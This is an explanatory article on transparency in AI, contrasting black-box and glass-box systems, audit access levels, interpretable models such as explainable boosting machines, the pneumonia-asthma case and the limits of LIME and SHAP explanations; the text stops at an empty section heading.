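# "Glass Box" and "Black Box" AI: What Transparency Does and Does Not Show About Trust and Security

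## What do "black box" and "glass box" mean when applied to AI?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a "black box" is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they either cannot see or cannot understand. A "glass box" is a system whose workings people can both see and understand. The terms come up when AI informs important decisions, such as whether a bank grants a loan, what diagnosis a patient receives, or which families a child-protection office looks at first. Many people who write about these systems believe that a glass box deserves more trust than a black box and is harder to attack. Both claims depend on what people can do with their view of the system's workings, and people can see those workings without understanding them.

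### The parts of an AI system

An algorithm is a set of procedures for a computer to follow. In older software, programmers write the rules for each decision by hand. Most current AI uses machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in a large set of examples, called the training data. The result is a model, which is the part that people use. Bagchi (2023) gives a simple example in *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box*, an essay that Scientific American reprinted from The Conversation. Training on pictures of dogs produces a "dog spotter", a model that shows whether a new picture contains a dog and where.

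What a model contains is mostly numbers, called parameters. Take a small model that scores loan applicants by adding up a few facts about them:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here the x's are facts, such as income or the number of missed payments, and b and the w's are the parameters. Each w sets how much one fact counts. Training starts from arbitrary values, compares the model's scores with what past borrowers did, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. A person can then read from the parameters how many points each missed payment takes off the score.

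A neural network is made up of many units, each of which computes a weighted sum like the one above, applies a simple function to it (a common one turns negative numbers into zero), and passes the result to units in the next layer. The first layer works on pixels or fragments of words. Later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones, so a parameter deep in the network multiplies a quantity that, unlike "missed payments", has no ready name. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks with billions of parameters. Anyone could check a single step with a pocket calculator, but it is hard to explain what billions of steps do together.

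### Where the words come from

The black box began as a problem in electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to work out what is inside by applying any voltage to the input and measuring the output. The problem also arose with real equipment. When a secret, sealed bomb-sight broke down, someone had to decide whether to send it for repair or scrap it without opening it. Petrick's *Building the Black Box* traces how cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in machines and living things, adopted the idea from electronic engineers in the 1950s and 1960s and extended it to a range of systems, including the human brain.

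Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, supplied the matching term "white box" in the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (first published in 1948). He defined a black box as apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, though we may not know what structure performs it. A white box is apparatus whose builder has constructed the relation between input and output according to a known plan. He warned that both terms were "convenient and figurative expressions of not very well determined usage", which is still true.

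Wiener fed the same random electrical noise into a black box and a bank of white boxes, then averaged the product of the black box's output and each white box's output. Each average set that white box's weight in a combined device. With the right weights, the combined device behaved like the black box, though Wiener noted that its internal structure might be vastly different. Many mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so someone can imitate a system's outputs well without knowing how it works. The same limit applies to people who study an AI model from outside.

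Software testers borrowed the terms next. In black-box testing, the tester ignores the code and checks whether a program gives the right output for a given input. In white-box testing, also called clear-box or glass-box testing, the tester reads the code and picks inputs that will run particular statements and branches. IEEE's *Glass box*, a reference entry from the engineers' professional association, notes that rules for the most critical airborne software require a demanding form of this coverage, and that testing every possible path through a program is generally infeasible once it contains loops. Tests based on the existing code may also miss a function that the programmer forgot to write.

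For testers, "glass box" means that they can see the source code. In machine learning, the term has come to mean that a person can understand how the model works. IEEE applies it there to models that are "intelligible by construction", such as short decision trees, rule lists and additive models (in which each input makes a separate contribution to the total, as in the loan score). InterpretML, a software toolkit, uses "glassbox" for models of this kind and distinguishes them from methods that explain black-box models after the fact.

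### Openness and intelligibility

Bagchi, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Purdue University, stays close to the older sense. He defines an AI system as a glass box if anyone may look at all three of its components: the algorithms, the training data and the model. Developers can hide any of them. The algorithm is often already public, so a company that wants to protect its intellectual property tends to hide the model or the data.

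He also acknowledges that researchers sometimes describe aspects of even these fully open systems as black boxes, because they do not fully understand how machine-learning algorithms operate, particularly the deep-learning algorithms that train neural networks with many layers. The term therefore has two meanings. One concerns openness, which means being allowed and able to see a system's code, training data or learned parameters. The other concerns intelligibility, which is how well a given person who sees the system can understand why it does what it does. An owner can make a system open by publishing some files, but publishing them does not make it intelligible.

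*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms by intelligibility alone, regardless of whether anybody has published the system. It sorts the AI that governments use into five classes. The glass-box class holds systems that learn their rules from data but whose learned logic experts, at least, can inspect. One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool is a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, so auditors can read its weights to learn which facts raise a score. The black-box class holds deep neural networks, with large language models as a special case. A large neural network whose owner had released everything would therefore be a black box under this typology, although Bagchi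 would class it as a glass box.

Treating the two properties separately gives four combinations:

| | People can follow how it reaches its outputs | Even experts cannot fully follow how it reaches its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to view** | A published rule list, such as a benefits office's printed eligibility rules | An open-weight language model, whose parameters anyone can download |
| **Hidden from view** | A lender's secret points score that adds up five facts about an applicant | A closed language model, which outsiders can only send questions to |

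The phrase "glass box" owes much of its appeal to the top left cell, where a reader can both see the rules and follow them. But much of the argument about AI concerns systems in the right-hand column. Publishing one of these moves it up a row but not into the left column, so readers can see its rules but still can't follow them. Some systems are hard to place. The company that sells COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't be sure how complicated it is.

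Some systems don't fit neatly into one cell. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters but often withhold the training data, which falls short of Bagchi's standard. On the other axis, size can make even simple methods hard to understand. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a linear model with thousands of variables, or a program with thousands of intersecting hand-written rules, can exceed what a human mind can hold. Understanding a rule also doesn't guarantee understanding its effects. In one of their examples, a program refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule is easy to understand, but it may discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave, and a reader would discover this only by asking whom it affects.

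The two-way split shows what is missing but not why. In her 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell, whose work Rystrøm and colleagues build on, separated three causes of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is lack of technical skill, since reading code takes specialist training. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning, which even specialists cannot follow.

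Suppose a company posts every file behind its language model online. The model is no longer secret, but it is as complex as before. A customer who cannot read code is no better off personally, although a journalist or a consumer group with an engineer on staff can now examine the files on the customer's behalf. Even with all the model's numbers, the engineer still cannot say why it gave a particular answer. If the company had instead published a five-line points score, disclosure would have removed almost the only obstacle to understanding it. Demands for disclosure make most sense where secrecy is the main obstacle, because where the obstacle is complexity, disclosure at best gives researchers something to study.

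### How far an examiner can look

A model's openness also depends on who is examining it. The engineers who built a closed language model have full access to it, the public does not, and outside auditors usually have a level of access in between. Researchers describe the auditors' access with terms from software and security testing. The definitions below follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

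| Access | What the examiner can use | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the examiner's choice and the resulting outputs | Running test questions; hunting by hand for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words | Using those probabilities to guide the hunt |
| White-box | All parameters and internal states, plus the ability to train the model further | Calculating failure-causing inputs directly; studying what the network computes |

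Many levels of grey-box access fall between black-box and white-box. The closest to white-box is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which an examiner can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They also define "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation and internal test results that surround a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative, so each level includes those below it. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor might have all of a model's parameters and know nothing about the data behind it. In practice, outside examiners of the most advanced systems often get only black-box access, and only if the developer grants it.

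Many language models write out a "chain of thought", a passage of reasoning, before they answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts reading this passage as black-box access, because the passage is text that the model outputs.

"Grey-box" is the least settled of these terms. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, uses it for the position of a business that runs another company's model. The business has the logs, the standing instructions it gave the model and a record of the model's actions, but no access to the model's internals. An auditor with grey-box access in Casper's sense might have access to internals but none of those records. The label "grey-box access" alone therefore gives readers of an audit little information about what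 the auditor could examine.

White-box access lets an examiner inspect an AI system more closely, but even this degree of openness does not guarantee that the examiner will understand what they find.

### Trust, trustworthiness and security

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. A bank can trust a clerk who then empties the vault, and people can be afraid to cross a sound bridge. Security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure could break the system's security policy, whether or not the component deserves trust.

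In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now being revised, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes trustworthy AI systems as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. NIST cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, though it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system has those qualities. It also holds that transparency increases confidence in a system by helping people understand it. However, this greater trust is good only if the system deserves it.

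Engineers use "security" broadly to mean dependability despite malice, error or accident. An attacker, a careless clerk and a power cut can all bring a system down, but only the attacker studies the defenses and adapts to them. NIST lists three common security concerns for AI: attackers may design inputs that cause a model to make mistakes (adversarial examples), insert corrupt examples into its training data (data poisoning), or steal the model or its data. No system withstands everything, so a claim of security means little without a threat model, a statement of which attackers, capabilities and harms the system is and is not meant to withstand.

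Bagchi's essay contains both of the popular arguments for glass boxes. The first is that transparency makes a system trustworthy. Bagchi suggests that a patient would want to know how a model reached a diagnosis, and that a business owner turned down by a bank would want to know why, in order to appeal or do better next time. This argument holds only if the patient or owner, or someone acting for them, can understand what is disclosed, the explanation is true of the system, and it changes what they do for the better. Transparency may instead just make people feel more confident in a system, whether or not it is good.

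The second argument is that transparency makes software secure because well-meaning testers can inspect it, find its weaknesses and report them. But attackers can inspect it too, so whether openness makes a system safer depends on who finds the weaknesses first and whether the defenders can repair the ones they find.

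## What makes a model understandable by design, and does it cost accuracy?

The patient and the business owner in Bagchi's essay both want to know how a model reached its decision. The most direct way to answer them is to use a model that is understandable by design, such as the loan score. A person can read the rules or weights that produce its outputs, so no second program is needed to explain them. Some of these models are hard to understand, and some are at least as accurate as black boxes, though researchers often assume otherwise.

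### Three tests of understanding

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. He distinguished three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if someone can explain in words what each input, parameter and calculation means. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to know, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution even with new data.

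A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. A person can work through three rules mentally but not three hundred. Even if each condition is in plain words, a rule near the bottom applies only to cases that no earlier rule covered, so a reader can't understand it without the rules above it.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. Lipton points out that the whole tree can grow much faster than the path to any one prediction. A tree ten yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,024 endings, but a prediction for one patient uses only ten questions. A doctor could check that prediction by hand without understanding the tree as a whole. Standard training programs choose each question without considering the questions that come after it. Some newer programs search for a tree that is provably the best of its kind,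 and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them.

Linear models do best on algorithmic transparency, because their training provably converges to a unique solution. Their weights are harder to interpret than they look, since the meaning of each one depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Vaccinated people are more likely to belong to these vulnerable groups, so if the model leaves the groups out, the vaccination weight reflects their extra risk.

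Lipton concludes that being a linear model, rule list or decision tree does not by itself make a model understandable. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than an unwieldy rule list. Anyone who calls a model a glass box should therefore state the model's size, its inputs and the kind of understanding it allows.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

Simple models can be crude. A linear model has to add the same amount of risk for every extra year of age, but real risks seldom rise in a straight line. Caruana, Lou and colleagues found in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the risk of dying from pneumonia is flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until about 66 and then climbs quickly until 90. A generalized additive model can capture this because it gives each input a curve of its own. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern version, which Nori, Jenkins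 and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as part of Microsoft's toolkit of that name. Its formula is:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of "yes". The baseline b₀ is the same for everybody. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one input, such as age, into a number of points. Each fⱼₖ does the same for a pair of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The software can draw each fⱼₖ as a heat map. The function g converts the outcome to a scale on which these points can be added. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so g converts it to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value.

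The name comes from boosting, a method that builds a model out of many small corrections. Training goes as follows:

1. Every curve starts flat, and the program calculates how far the baseline alone misses the true outcomes.
2. The program fits a very small decision tree to these errors, using only the first input, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve.
3. It recalculates the errors, does the same for the second input, and carries on through all the inputs in turn. It then goes back to the first and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times.
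4. It freezes the finished curves, ranks the possible pairs of inputs by how well each accounts for the remaining error, and fits the best pairs in the same round-robin way. Caruana (2020) describes this step in a lecture.

The fraction in step 2 is small because, with large steps, the first of two similar inputs would be credited with most of their shared effect, and the curves would depend on the order of the columns. Every tree in the age curve uses only age, so the program can add the trees up into one lookup table. To make a prediction, it looks up one value per term, adds the values and converts the sum into a probability.

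Here is an invented example, with a patient whose model has only three inputs:

| Term | Log-odds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Age | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Blood pressure | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| Asthma | −0.5 | −1.2 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. Without the asthma term, the total is −0.7 and the risk is about 33%. Anyone can see how much the term matters, and an editor can remove it without changing the rest of the model. Caruana and colleagues center each term so that it averages zero over the training data, so deleting one does not change the average score.

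An EBM is highly decomposable by Lipton's tests if its inputs have clear meanings. A person can also redo the sum for one patient. But few people could hold dozens of curves in mind at once, and training uses shortcuts that work well but don't guarantee a single answer.

### The pneumonia case

The asthma term in the example comes from a real project. In the mid-1990s, US researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

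A less accurate program, which learned written rules from the same kind of data, produced the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, who trained the neural networks, recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner.

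The records showed how patients fared after treatment, but the researchers needed to know who would be in danger without it. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions could have sent asthmatics home without the care that was keeping them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma column, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe. The project chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy, because anyone could change the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

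Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died, to train the type of additive model that EBMs implement. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that an expert could delete or redraw. Two more terms looked suspicious because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, perhaps for the same reason. The curve for heart rate exposed a quirk in the data. The rate was entered as zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had considered any rate between 40 and 120 normal and had not recorded it.

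None of this reduced accuracy. The additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees), 0.849 for a boosting method and 0.843 for logistic regression.

The case is good evidence that a visible term can reveal a dangerous pattern that accuracy scores miss. But finding it took a reader who knew some medicine and a pattern odd enough to notice. A misleading term that matched what doctors expected would have been much harder to spot. The repair also needed outside knowledge, because the records could not supply the correct value. Deleting the term treats asthmatics as average patients, although the doctors believed they were at higher risk. The 2015 study reanalyzed old records, so it did not test whether patients would do better if doctors used the repaired model.

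### Rudin's argument for high-stakes decisions

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should build models for high-stakes decisions that can be understood without a separate explanation method. Methods such as LIME and SHAP try to explain a black box, but their explanations may be wrong.

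She argues that this need not sacrifice accuracy, mainly because many models that work in quite different ways usually predict almost equally well on a limited, noisy data set. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If many models predict well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

Her best-known example involves COMPAS, the reoffending score with the secret formula. A program called CORELS, which searches for the best short rule list, learned the following rules from records in Broward County, Florida:

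- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could apply it without a computer and challenge the result if the court had miscounted the prior offenses. The comparison is strong evidence that secrecy and complexity added little accuracy here. Similar accuracy doesn't make the rules fair. The list treats young men differently from young women, and it predicts arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

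It is less clear how far the example generalizes. When many models predict well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This argument is weakest where the outcome depends on subtle interactions among many inputs, because then few models predict well and perhaps none of them is simple. Even if a simple model exists, a program has to find it. Billa and colleagues found that methods restricted to compact models take considerably longer to train, and they call the extra time an "interpretability tax".

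Lipton also worries that patients' health could suffer if doctors use a transparent model that they may find more comfortable but that predicts less well. Rudin's position is open to evidence on this point. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, urges people facing high-stakes decisions always to try for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and complains that most never try.

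### Accuracy on tables of data

Most of the evidence on accuracy concerns tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a fact about it. Nori and colleagues compared an EBM with four other methods on five data sets. The EBM came first or tied for first on four. On the fifth, about credit-card fraud, its AUC was 0.006 below that of the best method. Later work often repeats the conclusion that EBMs are about as accurate as less transparent methods. For example, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes them as comparable in accuracy to random forests and to XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Like EBMs, boosted trees add up many small trees, but each tree can mix several inputs, so the sum can't be separated into one curve per input.

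A larger test gives less favorable results. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 data sets and kept 51 that represent realistic tasks. Its leaderboard ranks methods by Elo, a rating system also used in chess. A method with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of head-to-head comparisons, and the score of a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000. The scores below come from a November 2026 version in *TabAbax* (2026). "Tuned" means the testers tried many settings for the method and combined the results.

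| Method | Understandable by design? | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes, if the inputs are few and clear | 861 | 988 |
| EBM | Yes, one curve at a time | 1,192 | 1,254 |
| Random forest | No | 1,000 | 1,173 |
| XGBoost | No | 1,209 | 1,359 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,184 | 1,411 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | No | 1,859 | – |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | – |

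With default settings, EBMs match boosted trees, and they beat random forests even after tuning. Nori and colleagues also used default settings for every method, which helps explain their result. Tuning helps boosted trees far more than it helps EBMs. Tuned LightGBM should beat a tuned EBM about 71% of the time, according to the Elo formula.

The gap depends on the task. LightGBM should win about 66% of the time when sorting cases into categories and about 89% of the time when predicting a quantity, such as a price, although the second estimate rests on only 13 data sets. Yet Billa and colleagues, who compared 16 understandable methods on 216 data sets, found that EBMs were among the best of them at predicting quantities. They found no stable ranking for sorting into categories, so a developer who wants an understandable classifier has to try several methods.

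The bottom two rows of the table more seriously challenge the claim that understandable models are as accurate as any. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. A user gives it the known cases along with the new one, and it predicts the answer without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters. Kumo-Tabular's lead over a tuned EBM implies that it should win about 98% of comparisons between the two. These networks are also opaque. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) searched an earlier one for meaningful internal steps and found some, but says that understanding of how such models compute their predictions is still very limited.

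Elo counts wins, however narrow. The differences in accuracy itself are often modest, at least between foundation models and boosted trees:

- *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models at 2 to 4 percentage points.
- *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 data sets.
- In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 data sets about loan defaults.
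- On eight medical data sets in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 and XGBoost were never more than about 0.03 apart, and XGBoost was ahead on the two large collections of intensive-care records.

A lender with millions of customers may care a great deal about two percentage points, while a clinic may prefer a model that its doctors can check. The average over 51 data sets can't show which model suits a particular problem, so the developer has to build both kinds and measure the difference.

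TabArena also covers only tasks in which new cases resemble the training data. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned, more conventional neural networks, which are also black boxes, still have an edge over its own model when the tables are very large, or when the predictions are for a later period or for a hospital absent from the training data.

Test scores can also be a misleading measure of what is lost by choosing an understandable model. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective was accurate on its test data because the asthma patients in that data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Correcting the asthma term would probably have lowered the model's score while making it safer to use. Some of a black box's lead may therefore come from patterns that its users would remove if they could see them, and test scores don't show how much.

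### Images and text

Additive models work because a column such as "age" means something by itself. But the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about whether a photograph shows a dog, since the dog could be anywhere in the frame, so a model with one curve per pixel would be both inaccurate and unreadable. The same is true of single letters in a sentence. TabArena excludes data sets derived from images because it was unclear whether methods for tables were a sensible way to handle them.

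Developers can convert pictures and text into columns first. In one benchmark that Prior Labs used, a separate neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, which the testers then condense to 30. An EBM could produce a curve for each of these 30 numbers, but nobody could say what the numbers stand for. Lipton describes the same loss of interpretability in older systems, where linear models performed nearly as well as neural networks only after engineers had fed them elaborate, artificial inputs.

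Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where understandable models could replace black boxes. Her example is a network that justifies its answer by matching parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of one bird with the head of another. A person can judge whether the two parts look alike, but a deep network still calculates how similar they are. For text, some developers are trying to build language models that are interpretable from the start, as part of the wider effort to understand large networks.

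### Limits of a readable model

Even a model built on ordinary tables can be too large for a person to read in full. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days of going home. It had 4,456 terms and was as accurate as the best black box they tried. They looked at the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than examining the whole model. One patient's list was dominated by 40 past hospital stays, many of them recent, and another's by chemotherapy drugs. Such a list is useful to a doctor, but an inspector who has to find every mistake like the asthma one would need to check thousands of graphs.

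Correlated inputs are a harder problem because they make the individual curves ambiguous. Suppose two columns always contain the same number, x. A model that adds 2x for the first column and nothing for the second makes the same predictions as one that adds 3x for the first and subtracts x for the second. The second column is irrelevant in the first model but appears to lower risk in the other. Training in small steps that alternate between the columns tends to share the effect between them. This is a reasonable convention, but other splits fit the data equally well.

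Real columns seldom overlap so completely, but a milder version of the problem is common. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining would change the curves for other inputs. Developers can delete the asthma term from the trained model without changing the other terms, but if they drop the asthma column and retrain, the model may recover part of the same pattern from related columns, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to notice.

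The software version can also change the curves. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page notes that in February 2024 the toolkit stopped using a pure round-robin by default, which can improve accuracy but may alter the graphs. Two analysts with the same data and different versions could reach different conclusions about what drives the outcome. Rudin's argument also implies that when many models fit the data about equally well, several simple ones may be among them, and they may disagree. Each model's curves correctly show its own calculations, but a reader who wants to learn about the disease should check whether a curve keeps its shape across several good models.

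Even a curve that keeps its shape shows only an association. The asthma pattern appeared in the rules of the 1990s, in logistic regression and in the additive model of 2015, and each time it reflected the treatment asthmatics received. Whether the pattern counts as an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model suitable for health insurers, who want to predict how patients will fare under the care they normally get. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic patient, however, needs to know what would happen without that care.

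## How far can an explanation added afterwards be relied on?

People can see the curves that produce an explainable boosting machine's output. Deep neural networks and large collections of trees have nothing as easy to read, so developers often use a second program to explain a model's output afterwards. The bank in Bagchi's essay could use such a program to tell a business owner why it refused the loan.

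A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can sound sensible and still be false. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the output. Tests of faithfulness have given mixed results, and even a faithful explanation may not answer the reader's question.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model to a black box in the neighborhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, since it needs only black-box access. To explain why a program put a message in a particular category, LIME takes these steps:

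1. It makes several thousand copies of the message and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only as many words as a person can comfortably read.

The words in the linear model and their weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

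L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words remain in it. L is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' outputs, each multiplied by the copy's weight, πₓ(z), so errors on copies that differ greatly from the original matter little. Ω(g) penalizes complexity and in practice rules out any g with too many words. For pictures, LIME grays out patches instead of deleting words.

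Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right on 94% of test messages. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a pattern peculiar to that data set, so it would have been less accurate on other messages.

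LIME works badly if the black box's output changes abruptly even among very similar inputs, because no linear model fits it there. LIME can also explain an output only in terms of the pieces of the input that it varies, such as patches of an image. A list of patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the label depends on the color of the whole picture.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the difference between a particular output and the model's average output (the baseline) and divides it among the model's inputs. It does this with a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

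SHAP starts with the baseline, which is the best guess about the output for someone who knows nothing about the applicant. It then reveals the applicant's facts one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The size of each change depends on which facts came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The result is the input's Shapley value, or credit:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

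There are n inputs, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the expected output once the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when i is revealed next. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that no other way of adding up credits meets three conditions. The baseline and the credits must sum exactly to the output. A missing input must get no credit. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its credit must not fall. Exact calculation is slow because the number of sets doubles with each extra input, so most programs estimate the credits from a sample. One version, KernelSHAP, estimates them with a weighted regression much like LIME's.

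LIME's estimates tend to be less stable than SHAP's. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's sampling made its results for a single case vary 2.5 to 4.6 times as much.

### Two models with the same explanation

The three conditions make SHAP's bookkeeping consistent, but they don't ensure that a credit predicts what happens when an input changes. Suppose that Model A approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has a steady job (x₁ = 1) and no missed payments (x₂ = 1). Half of applicants meet each condition, independently of the other, so the baseline is 0.25. For an applicant who meets both, the credits are:

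| Order of revealing | Credit for the job | Credit for payments |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 |
| Payments first | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Model B is a points score, 0.25 + 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its baseline is also 0.25, and it also outputs 1 for this applicant. Learning that the applicant has a job moves x₁ from its average of 0.5 up to 1, which adds 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the same goes for payments. The two explanations are therefore identical, but the models react differently if the applicant loses the job:

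| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Output for this applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for each input | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Output without the job | 0 | 0.25 |

The output falls by 1 in Model A and by 0.75 in Model B, whereas SHAP's credit is 0.375. The credit is correct, but it measures the difference between having a job and not knowing whether the applicant has one, while the applicant wants to know the difference between having a job and losing it.

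In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general version that covers SHAP and integrated gradients, a similar method for neural networks. If the black box could be any model from a reasonably flexible class, such as ordinary neural networks, these methods can give an input the same credit in two models even though raising that input raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Someone who sees only the credit can't do better than guessing which model they have. A positive credit doesn't show that raising the input would raise the output, and a credit of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the input.

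The theorem concerns the worst case, and real training might rarely produce such models. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets and checked whether the credits predicted the effects of small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing. LIME and plain gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each input) sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

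SHAP explanations are more informative when the reader already knows that the model is simple. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases. The paper proves that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. This is a problem because people use SHAP mainly to explain complex models. The paper suggests supplying extra facts with the explanation, such as a limit on how sharply the model's output can change.

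### Tests on real networks

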